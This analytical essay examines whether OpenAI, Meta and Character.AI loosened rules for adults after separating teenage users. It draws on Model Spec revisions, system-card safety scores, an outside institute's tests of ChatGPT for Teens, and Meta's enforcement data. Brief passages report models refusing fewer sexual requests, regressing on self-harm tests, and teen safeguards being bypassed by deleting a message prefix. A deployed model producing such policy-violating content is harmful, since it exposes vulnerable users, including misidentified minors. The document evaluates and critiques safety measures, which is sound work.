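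OpenAI's flirtation rule is looser for adults than for teenagers, but that is not evidence that the company loosened its rules after the teen version arrived. Altman described the adult rule in September 2025 as an example of freedoms that OpenAI had already been extending. The company did tie permission for erotica to age checks, but it has not introduced that permission. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the correct response is to decline to write anything sexually explicit and offer a steamy story without graphic detail.

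The differences in defaults come from OpenAI making the teen version stricter. In its first under-18 principles, OpenAI told the model to take extra care with romantic or sexual roleplay, body image, dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In August 2026, it barred the teen version from using romantic language at all or implying that it is conscious. It also added parental alerts about eating disorders. These steps left adults less protected relative to teenagers but did not loosen the rules for adults, so a wider gap between the two versions is not enough to show that adult rules have become looser.

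These are written rules and announced features, and ChatGPT may not behave as they describe. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that OpenAI does not guarantee that every answer to a teenager will be appropriate.

### Did later versions relax the general rules?

If the teen version had led OpenAI to loosen its general rules, successive versions of the Model Spec might show it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise each revision from September 2025.

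The first revision, on 12 September 2025, came four days before Altman's post. It put root rules above system rules, which had previously had top-level authority. The main reason OpenAI gave was that its models were increasingly used as agents, which carry out tasks as well as chat. But the new order also matters for adult content, because the rule against erotica is a system rule. OpenAI can override a system rule with a message to the model. It could therefore allow erotica for verified adults without changing the rule's text, and someone checking only the text would miss the loosening.

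The same revision replaced flat refusals with what OpenAI calls safe completion, in which the model gives whatever part of an answer is safe. That could reduce refusals without permitting anything harmful.

The next revision, on 27 October 2025, made the written rules stricter for all users, including adults, less than two weeks after Altman had promised to relax the mental-health restrictions. OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages the model from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. The new section is a root rule, so a future adult mode could not switch it off unless OpenAI rewrote it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also updated its standard model to recognise distress more accurately.

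The December 2025 revision added the under-18 principles and made what OpenAI called minor edits. The August 2026 revision clarified how the model should relate to teenagers and made changes unrelated to age, such as to how the model should respond to false premises in a question.

On 29 October 2026, ten weeks after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI announced a much larger rewrite of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He found that the "red lines", OpenAI's firmest commitments, had not changed.

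Mowshowitz did find that OpenAI had relaxed one general rule, which tells the model to limit the side effects of its actions, for instance by avoiding steps it cannot undo. OpenAI changed this from a root rule to one that users can override. The change concerns agents and has no obvious connection with teenagers. OpenAI's summary of the revision also mentions adjustments to "some behavioral defaults" without listing them, so OpenAI may have relaxed other rules that matter more to adults who use ChatGPT for conversation.

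OpenAI's clearest relaxation of a rule on sexual content came in February 2025, before it had announced any plan to sort users by age. The written rules offer little evidence that OpenAI loosened the general product after teenagers got their own version.

Changes in training are harder to judge. On 3 March 2026, six weeks after the wider rollout of age prediction began, OpenAI updated its standard model to give fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, saying it was responding to user feedback. The update may have removed only pointless warnings, or also some that vulnerable adults needed. Only tests comparing the model before and after the update could show which.

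### Could OpenAI protect adults too?

On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, the technology writer Mike Elgan argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that the product amounted to an admission of guilt. He wrote that by switching certain features off for teenagers, OpenAI had shown that it knows which features are harmful and can remove them. In his view, OpenAI left them on for adults because they make money. Attached users are less likely to switch to a rival chatbot, and compulsive users see more advertising and have more reason to subscribe.

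Elgan supports this with OpenAI's research. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it warned that the model's ability to remember personal details could lead to dependence. A study by OpenAI and MIT found that people who used chatbots more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on them. In October 2025, OpenAI published a definition of unhealthy attachment and an estimate of how many users showed it. Elgan writes that ten months later, only teenagers got the safer configuration.

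Elgan is right that OpenAI could apply the teen rules to adults without building anything new, since both versions run on the same model. The study of daily use is weaker support for his argument, because lonely people may already use chatbots more. The last step of his argument overlooks the October 2025 rule on real-world ties, which covers emotional reliance and applies to adults as well as teenagers, though OpenAI may not have followed it well enough. Elgan also concedes that the adult version already deflects conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that the teen version is only slightly stricter about them.

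His case also depends on the idea that a feature harmful enough to remove for teenagers is too harmful to offer adults. The counterargument is that adults are entitled to make choices, including risky ones, that society does not leave to a 14-year-old. A ban on fiction about suicide may be sensible for teenagers, but extending it to adults would be a serious loss to novelists. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to giving users as much autonomy as is safe and to avoiding paternalism. On this view, a company can allow something for adults and forbid it for teenagers without conceding that it is too harmful for adults.

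Autonomy is a good reason to let adults use a feature, but a much weaker reason to turn it on by default. An adult who asks a chatbot to play a romantic partner has made a choice, but one who asks for help with a cover letter and over several months comes to rely on the chatbot for affection may never have chosen that. OpenAI could give adults the teen version's defaults on romantic language and implied feelings, and let them change those defaults. That would respect their autonomy and meet much of Elgan's objection, though it would cause some inconvenience for people who like a warmer chatbot and might reduce OpenAI's revenue.

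The profit motive is plausible, but the erotica plan shows that it doesn't always lead companies to choose the riskier product. Investors reportedly opposed the adult mode because they expected it to earn little and badly damage OpenAI's reputation. Elgan could fairly reply that this was also a commercial decision, and that users' attachment is worth far more to the company than erotica.

OpenAI applies the teen version when it is unsure of someone's age, which only partly addresses Elgan's complaint about the protection of everyone other than minors. The rule is meant to protect children the company might otherwise miss, even if it annoys some adults who get the stricter version. It protects adults only by accident, so a 19-year-old who uses ChatGPT mostly for coursework might get the stricter version, while a lonely 50-year-old whom the system easily identifies as an adult gets the general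 one.

Elgan claims that OpenAI failed to tighten its rules for adults, not that it loosened them. This could also be an effect of the teen version. Without a separate version, OpenAI would have had to choose in August 2026 between banning romantic language for everyone and allowing it for 13-year-olds. After the Raine lawsuit, it might well have chosen the ban. In that case, the teen version left adults with looser rules than they would otherwise have had, even though no rule for adults changed. Part of that difference would be a separation effect, because many adults want a chatbot that can be romantic. The rest would be protection that some adults needed and did not get. Comparing old and new versions of the Model Spec would not reveal that missing protection.

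## OpenAI's safety scores for adult and teenage users

A chatbot can become less strict without any change to its written rules, so tests of its behaviour matter too. OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card with each major model. The report usually compares the new model's scores with those of the models it replaces. In August 2026, OpenAI added separate scores for how well its models follow the rules for teenagers.

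OpenAI released two models on the same day in August 2026, and the general and teenage safety scores diverged for only one of them. A fall in the general scores alongside a rise in the teenage scores could mean that OpenAI became less careful with adults because teenagers were already protected, but the details suggest a flaw in the model more than a decision about adults.

### How the tests work

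OpenAI calls its main test sets Production Benchmarks. It collects difficult conversations that represent real use of ChatGPT, sorts them by subject, and has the model answer them. A second language model grades the answers against OpenAI's policy, according to an October 2025 addendum from OpenAI. The score is the share of answers that do not break the policy, so a score of 0.914 on sexual content means the grader found violations in 8.6% of answers.

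ChatGPT breaks the rules less often in everyday use than in these tests, because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose one everyday conversation in 1,000 is as hard as those in the test, and the model handles all the others correctly. If its score fell from 0.970 to 0.914, violations would rise from 3 in every 100,000 everyday conversations to about 9. They would still be rare, but ChatGPT has over a billion users a week. If each had one conversation, violations would rise from 30,000 a week to 86,000. The filters that OpenAI leaves out of these tests would stop some of the answers that break the rules.

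Choosing conversations this way also tends to make new models look safer than they are, because a test made from an old model's mistakes contains few of the mistakes that only a new model would make. A modest rise in score is therefore weak evidence of progress, and a fall deserves more attention.

Scores from different cards are not comparable because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time, and OpenAI warns readers against comparing them. Each card includes new scores for some earlier models, so readers can safely compare models within a single card.

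### The model that refused fewer sexual requests

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Altman had originally promised that erotica would be available to verified adults that month. OpenAI disclosed in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused fewer requests for mature content, specifically sexualised text.

OpenAI said this made no material difference to users it knew to be minors. Its existing safeguards already reduced their access to gore, viral challenges, and sexual, romantic and violent roleplay. For everyone else, it added system-level safeguards to ChatGPT, and its automated and manual tests suggested these helped.

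OpenAI does not say what caused the change. The timing is one reason to suspect that the company chose to make the model looser. Another is the Financial Times's later report that engineers trained models on sexual material for the adult mode, since some of that work could have affected GPT-5.2 Instant.

But OpenAI probably did not want the change. It called the behaviour an "issue" and added filters to counter it. It also said that the change did not affect "other types of disallowed sexual content", which implies that at least some of the sexualised text was against its policy. By then, it had also postponed the adult mode to the following year.

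OpenAI still decided to release the model with filters around it instead of retraining it first. Separate protections for minors probably made that decision easier, since the company could say that the users it worried about most were unaffected. But that claim applied only to known minors. OpenAI was just starting to introduce age prediction, so a 15-year-old who had registered as an adult was among the "other users" and relied on the new filters. The company gave no figures for how much the filters caught.

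The card's other scores do not suggest that OpenAI was relaxing its protections for adults in general. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 on mental health, up from 0.883 for its predecessor, and improved slightly on self-harm, from 0.925 to 0.938. These scores came two months after Altman said OpenAI would relax its mental-health restrictions. The model's scores fell from 0.897 to 0.802 on hate and from 0.836 to 0.770 on harassment, but neither subject is obviously connected to separating teenagers from adults. Scores often move by this much between models, so a single fall is weak evidence of a change in approach.

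### August 2026: the scores diverge for one model

On 6 August 2026, twelve days before ChatGPT for Teens launched, OpenAI updated the models behind ChatGPT. Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna apparently became the default on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for this update, contains its first dedicated tests for users under 18. The table compares both models with the one they replaced, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant.

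| Test | June model | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| General: gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| General: self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| General: self-harm in long simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Under 18: sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Under 18: gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Under 18: self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
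| Under 18: eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Under 18: age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Under 18: emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Sol's results are consistent with OpenAI having become less careful with adults. On the general test of sexual content, the share of answers that broke the rules almost tripled, from 3.0% to 8.6%. On the teenage tests, violations roughly halved for eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities.

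OpenAI says that Sol's scores on the Production Benchmarks, which do not include the long simulated conversations, differed significantly from the June model's only on sexual content and gore. Both scores fell, and chance is an unlikely explanation. On the teenage tests, OpenAI describes "gains" but then says it found no statistically significant differences.

That second statement is hard to reconcile with the scores. A rise from 0.635 to 0.808 would normally fail a standard significance test only if each model had given fewer than about 50 answers. But two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.635 and 0.637 on the same test, and a difference that small normally requires more than 300 answers. OpenAI may have graded many answers to a small number of conversations, or it may have meant only that performance was similar overall. The gains in the teenage scores may also partly reflect how OpenAI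 chose the conversations. If it drew them from GPT-5.5's failures, any new model would have looked better.

There are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI deliberately loosened Sol's rules for adults. Luna came out on the same day, and its scores on sexual content and gore rose for both adults and teenagers. If OpenAI had decided to give adults more freedom, it would probably have done so in both models, unless it wanted to reserve that freedom for paying users. The general test also measures violations of the policy for adults. If OpenAI had decided to permit more, it would have changed that policy, and the newly permitted answers would no longer have counted as failures.

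Sol's score on sexual content was also unusual only compared with the previous few months. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.836 before its May update, 0.989 after it and 0.970 after the June update. Sol scored 0.914, which was worse than both updated versions but better than the original.

OpenAI responded differently to the two falls in scores. For sexual content, it said it used an additional safeguard to stop graphic erotic material from reaching any user. For gore, it mentioned only the extra protections for people it believed might be under 18. Those protections do nothing for adults, even though the general test had shown Sol breaking OpenAI's own rules for adults more often.

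This is the closest OpenAI comes in these scores to using its teen protections to excuse a weaker general product. The example is minor because the company may have other gore filters it did not mention, and many adults would not mind a violent scene they had asked for. The same response would be much harder to defend for self-harm.

### The fall on self-harm

Both August models did worse than the June model in a test of long conversations about self-harm. A program plays the user and adapts to what the chatbot says, and OpenAI grades every answer instead of only the last. The share of answers that broke the rules rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with Sol and 8.9% with Luna. OpenAI described Sol's result as a statistically significant regression.

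This result matters more than the one on gore, because adults need this protection as much as teenagers do. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It did not cite its protections for teenagers to defend the fall. Both models still scored well above the earlier versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, which ranged from 0.839 to 0.852.

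The problem seems most likely to be a side effect of training the new models. OpenAI published no teenage version of the long-conversation test, so the card does not show whether teenagers were any better protected. Scores on its standard self-harm tests, which grade only the final answer, barely changed for adults or teenagers.

### Later releases

Adult and teenage safety scores moved in the same direction with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every general safety test and beat it on all six teenage tests. The largest teenage gains were again on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities. Astra also did significantly better in conversations where signs of self-harm or planned violence emerged gradually, which benefits adults too.

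So the August divergence did not become a trend with the next major model. But Astra may not have fully reversed Sol's decline, because a model could match Sol on sexual content and still do worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which Sol had replaced.

OpenAI now regularly reports the paired tests. Both OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, include a section on users under 18 alongside the general one. When a release scores worse for both groups, the likely cause is a weakness in the model they share. A decline for adults alone gives more reason to suspect that OpenAI loosened its rules for them, though the August results show that it can have other causes.

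OpenAI updated its models so often that the effect of the teen launch is difficult to measure. ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August, between the model updates of 6 August and 3 September. More updates followed in September and October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. A researcher who compared adults' experience of ChatGPT in July and October would be comparing different models, and could easily attribute a change caused by new training to the teen version.

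### What a score can miss

The most serious limit of these scores is that they measure compliance with OpenAI's current policy. If the company relaxes that policy, the scores may stay the same or even rise.

Suppose a test contains 100 requests for explicit stories, and the policy forbids them all. A model that writes ten of the stories scores 0.90. The company then decides to allow such stories for adults, and its next model writes 60 of them. None of these breaks the new policy, so the safety score on the same requests rises to 1.00 even though the product has become much looser.

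Comparing models within one card does not solve this. If OpenAI grades every model in the card against the current policy, the old model's ten stories are acceptable too, and both models score 1.00. The comparison shows whether the new model follows today's rules better than the old one, but not whether those rules are weaker than last year's.

A safety score can fail to reflect a real change in a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text than its predecessor, yet its score for sexual content rose slightly, from 0.917 to 0.927. Perhaps the policy allowed most of the additional text, or the test contained few requests of that kind. Readers learned of the change only because OpenAI chose to describe it in words.

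Policy changes can also distort the teenage scores, in the opposite direction. The adult score might hold steady even though a rule has been loosened, while the teenage score might drop because a rule has become stricter. After OpenAI barred the teen version from using romantic language, for example, a model that talked to teenagers exactly as before would break the rules more often and could score worse.

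The grader can also be wrong. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 against attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, down from 0.976 for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest appeared to come from a real decline in how the model handled some illicit requests.

These problems are a good reason to want tests with a fixed standard set outside the company. One outside group has run such tests on the teen version.

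### Does the teen version work?

Looser rules for adults are easier to defend if teenagers are well protected in a separate version. On 7 October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

The institute happened to run its full set of teenage tests on ChatGPT in July and early August, just before the launch. After the launch, it confirmed that its test accounts had the new mode, then sent the same prompts from the same kinds of account. It called the launch a "natural experiment", meaning it could compare results before and after a change it had not arranged.

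*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports failures in five key areas. The institute's summary covers parental alerts, help in a crisis, friend-like conversation, schoolwork and detecting teenagers who register as adults.

The parental alerts performed worst. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on a new account linked to a parent and spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. The parent's account received no alert. Other testers continued for as long as an hour, and still no alert arrived. Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects, so the institute suspects that the system relies more on a user's history than on how serious a message is.

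OpenAI had promised alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", and it has reason to be cautious because a false alarm could expose a private conversation to a parent. Sending alerts only after a pattern of messages would produce fewer false alarms. But a teenager can open an account on the day of a crisis, and several of the messages Fowler quotes were explicit enough that each should have triggered an alert on its own.

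ChatGPT also failed to direct teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have. It scored below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five severe harms the institute treats as red lines. It still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, despite OpenAI's new rules against this.

Students could skip the tutoring in Study mode by choosing "Show me the answer". They could bypass the study hours their parents had set by deleting a short prefix from their message.

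The last failure affects the general product most directly. Test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version over many days of use, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI's age prediction relies partly on an account's history, so it might eventually have moved some of these accounts. Until an account is moved, a child using it gets the adult rules, however good the teen version is.

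The institute takes money from the AI industry, including companies whose products it assesses, but says it has sole control over its findings. The timing of the tests is a bigger problem, because OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's models on 6 August, near the end of the first round, and released Astra before the institute published its results. The institute reports that some protections got worse with the teen mode, but some of that decline could have come from the new models, which had done worse in OpenAI's own tests of long conversations about self-harm.

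The institute's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's teenage score for self-harm, 0.987 for Sol, probably because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI checks whether an answer contains something its policy forbids, while the institute also checks whether ChatGPT takes steps the institute considers necessary, such as suggesting a crisis line. A sympathetic answer that never mentions outside help could pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's. Scoring the model's answers also would not reveal that parental alerts do not arrive, because the alerts are a separate system.

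The failures weaken the case for loosening some adult restrictions more than others. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay with teenagers, the subject on which OpenAI most wanted to give adults more freedom, but it did badly on mental health, where Altman had also proposed relaxing restrictions. The institute's tests therefore give OpenAI little reason to withhold erotica from adults who have proved their age, but a strong reason to be careful about relaxing protections for people in distress, because some of the people relying on those protections in the adult version are children whom OpenAI has failed to identify.

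Fowler argues that OpenAI should restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version. That would remove teenagers who give their real age, but those who claim to be adults could stay unless OpenAI also improved its age checks. OpenAI would then find it easier to describe ChatGPT as a product for adults and loosen its rules, and the teenagers who remained would have only those looser rules to protect them.

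## Meta and Character.AI after they separated teenage users

Meta and Character.AI separated teenagers from adults before OpenAI launched its teen version, so any effect on adults has had longer to appear. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced stricter accounts for teenagers in September 2024 and relaxed its general speech rules less than four months later. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, barred minors from those chats in November 2025, which is close to what Fowler wants OpenAI to do. Most of the evidence on Meta concerns social media posts rather than AI products, but the company regularly publishes estimates of how much rule-breaking content people see.

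### Meta's changes for teenagers and for everyone else

Instagram (2024) launched Teen Accounts on 17 September 2024. The accounts limit who can contact teenagers and what teenagers see, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to make the settings less strict. In later updates to its launch announcement, Meta (2024) reported that it began extending the accounts to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025. By June, they were available in every country where Instagram operates.

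Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced looser rules for all users on 7 January 2025. Meta rewrote its policy on hateful conduct, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company deleted a sentence saying that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it improved them, and raised the confidence threshold at which others could remove a post. It began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

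In October 2025, Meta tightened its rules for teenagers to match more closely the criteria for PG-13, an American film rating. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), Instagram would hide or stop recommending posts with strong language, risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia, and would block teenagers from searching for words such as "gore". Parents could choose an even stricter setting. Meta later reworded the announcement twice, the second time after an agreement with the MPA, the film industry association behind the ratings, to make clear that the association had not endorsed the settings. Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) announced the wider international launch in April 2026.

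Within nine months, Meta loosened its rules for adults and tightened them for teenagers. At OpenAI, the documented differences in defaults came only from tightening the teen version. Meta's looser general rules may have made stricter teen settings more necessary, but the company said it wanted to use a standard that parents already knew.

### Did Meta use teenagers to justify the change?

Free expression was the main reason Meta gave. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said "it's time to get back to our roots around free expression" and complained that governments and the traditional media had "pushed to censor more and more". He also wanted Meta to remove fewer posts by mistake. Neither reason is related to teenagers having separate accounts.

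Meta mentioned teenagers in May 2025, when it published its first figures since the change. It wrote that "we also want to make sure teens are having the safest experience possible". To protect them, it said it would keep looking for the most severe harms and keep hiding other harmful content from them, such as bullying, without waiting for someone to report it. Meta was offering reassurance that teenagers would be spared the effects of the change, but it did not argue that protecting them allowed it to relax the general rules.

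But a reassurance can make a change easier to carry out. If Meta had been unable to treat teenagers differently, relaxing its enforcement on bullying would have exposed 13-year-olds to more of it, and the company might have held back. If separate treatment did make Meta more willing to relax that enforcement, some of the change would be a separation effect, since many adults can put up with rougher arguments than children can. The hateful conduct rules, however, mainly protected groups of people of all ages, so if Teen Accounts led Meta to relax them, most of that change would be compensating loosening.

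The order of events on Facebook makes that unlikely. Meta relaxed the rules there in January 2025, three months before it began bringing Teen Accounts to the platform. If Teen Accounts had been the cause, Meta might have started with Instagram, which already had them, but it changed its hateful conduct rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads together. A link is still possible, because Meta may have expected to extend Teen Accounts soon, and its bullying policy separately gives minors extra protection.

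### What happened to harmful content

Meta's main measure is *prevalence*, its estimate of the share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. Meta calculates it by sampling content and labelling the violations. A prevalence of 0.09% means about nine in every 10,000 views were of rule-breaking content.

In February 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) stated that the January changes had not meaningfully affected prevalence so far. In the next quarter, prevalence on Facebook rose slightly in two categories. Bullying and harassment went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose more, and continued to rise after that quarter.

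| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (Last quarter before the new rules) |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Rose again | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better training for the people who label samples |
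| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but the new rules cannot explain all of that increase. The clearest evidence against Meta is its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), which attributes the spring 2025 rise to changes Meta had made to reduce mistakes and adds that the company had since taken steps to limit the increase. The large jump that summer is harder to interpret, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes it largely to a change in labelling. That explanation is plausible, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had attributed a rise in the same category to better labelling well before Zuckerberg's announcement.

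Other categories rose in some cases and fell in others. On Instagram, nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) again attributes to changes in labelling. On Facebook, the same category fell to 0.07–0.08% by spring 2026 after Meta used language models to find posts it had been missing, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

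Meta estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of posts a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It then reported halving its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025 and cutting them by more than 75% by the summer. Worldwide, about one removal in ten was still wrong that autumn.

Those numbers suggest that Meta made fewer mistakes largely by removing less. Suppose it used to remove 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly. Cutting mistakes by 75% leaves about four. If one removal in ten is still wrong, Meta now removes about 40 posts, and correct removals have fallen from 85 to fewer than 40. The real fall may be smaller, because the 75% figure covers only the United States, where accuracy may now be better than the worldwide average. But Meta confirmed that it acted on less content across a range of policies. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise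 in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018.

Like OpenAI's safety scores, prevalence can miss harm when the rules change. The digital rights group SMEX points out that fewer posts count as violations under narrower rules. The bullying measure misses even more because it counts only cases that Meta can judge without a deeper understanding of the context.

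An outside study found a much larger change. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's announcement, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000 and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that the researchers judged all the comments against Meta's current policies, so the narrower rules could not make the later counts look smaller by comparison.

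The researchers used language models to classify the comments. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the models were about 79% accurate, which is low for counting something as rare as a threat, although the errors would affect both periods. A bigger problem is that threats might have risen sharply under the old rules too, because the second period began as Donald Trump returned to office and included serious political violence, such as the killing of Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota legislator. Studying comments about the same politicians on another platform would help separate the effect of the rule change from the effect of these events.

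Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. That could be true even if the study is right, because comments on politicians' posts are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

### Better explanations for Meta's change

American politics explains the timing better than Teen Accounts do. Zuckerberg made his announcement 13 days before Trump's inauguration and described the recent elections as a turning point. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* that Joel Kaplan, a Republican, had taken over as Meta's head of public policy the week before, and that the company was moving moderation teams from California to Texas to counter a perception of liberal bias. Ben Leiner, a business lecturer at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that the change was a tactic to win favour with the new administration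 and cut moderation costs.

Complaints about wrongful removals also explain part of the change. Nick Clegg, Kaplan's predecessor, had said in December 2024 that Meta's error rates were "too high", according to The Post Millennial. Meta had also reduced its removals of drug-related posts on Instagram that quarter because it had been removing too many. Independent critics agreed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), an American civil liberties group, said that automated flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes" and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

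Wrongful removals are a good reason to require more certainty from a filter, but a poor reason to narrow the definition of hate speech, because that changes which removals count as wrongful. Politics explains the narrower definition more easily. Together, wrongful removals and politics explain most of what Meta did, and Meta would probably have done it without Teen Accounts.

### Meta's AI characters

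Meta also runs chatbots that play characters. It first gave teenagers a stricter version, then temporarily excluded them. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) said that teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. It also promised controls that would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with characters or block individual ones.

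In January 2026, before most of those controls had arrived, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. The pause covered people who gave a teenager's date of birth and those Meta's software flagged as suspected teenagers. They could still use Meta's general AI assistant, with protections for their age. Fortune (2026) reports that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta had put children at risk of sexual exploitation.

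A Meta spokesperson told The Verge (2026) that the company had stopped teenagers from using its existing characters because it was building new ones for both adults and teenagers and did not want to build the parental controls twice. Meta announced no new freedoms for adults, who could still use the existing characters. Its plan to have adults and teenagers share the new characters makes it seem less likely that it was preparing to loosen the rules for adults.

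### Why exclusion differs from a stricter version

Excluding minors makes it easier for a company to present the remaining product as one for adults. It may also give the company a stronger commercial motive to loosen the rules. After giving up some of its users, the company needs to keep the rest, and it may try to do so by allowing them more.

Banning teenagers also gives them more reason to lie about their age than a stricter version does, because a 15-year-old using the stricter version loses romantic roleplay but can still chat. In the earlier worked example, a company that mistakes a tenth of teenagers for adults should set its adult rule at 0.521. If a ban led half of the teenagers to pass as adults, the right setting would rise to 0.587. A company that bans teenagers therefore needs better age checks than one with a teen version, or stricter rules for the people it believes are adults.

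A child can get past the checks without deceiving anyone by using an adult's account with permission, and no age check on the account holder would detect this. Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, told TIME that his six-year-old daughter talked to characters through his account, under his supervision.

### What changed for adults on Character.AI

Character.AI had a stricter version for minors before it excluded them. The first family sued in October 2024, over the death of a 14-year-old boy, and two more sued that December. By July 2025, the company had changed its model for under-18s to make suggestive content less likely and had offered parents a weekly email about their child's activity, according to CNN (2025). According to the company's guidelines, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the under-18 model has "additional and more conservative classifiers" than the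 adult one.

Anand wanted to loosen the filter while minors were still using the chats. When he became chief executive in June 2025, he told users that one of his priorities was to make it "less overbearing", because it often blocked harmless material, such as a mention of blood in a vampire story. Users had been complaining about the filters since at least 2024, as 404 Media reported. The stricter model for minors may have made Anand's plan easier to consider, but he did not cite it. Like Meta, he objected to mistakes in filtering.

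The ban came four months later. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Minors kept some other features, including a feed of AI-generated videos they could modify. Anand told TIME that the lawsuits had not determined the timing, and that he was influenced by research suggesting long-term chatbot use could be unhealthy or was poorly understood. He expected to bring the chats back for minors once the technology was safer.

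That research also covered adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) includes the objection that the ban did not change the company's design incentives, even though adults are susceptible too. If Character.AI stopped worrying about dependence once its users were officially adults, that would be compensating loosening, even if its rules stayed the same.

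There is no good evidence that Character.AI loosened its adult product after the ban. ConductAtlas (2026) noticed a change to the terms of service in July 2026 and judged it purely technical. It found the same text in the community guidelines in May and October 2026, and they still prohibited pornographic content and nudity. Those records begin almost six months after the ban, so they could miss an earlier change. But in May the guidelines still described how minors "interact with an age-appropriate model", which suggests that the company had not thoroughly rewritten them for an adult audience.

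There is even less evidence about the filters. No published test compares the adult model's answers to the same prompts before and after November 2025. Anand could have made the filter less strict, as he said he would, without changing the guidelines.

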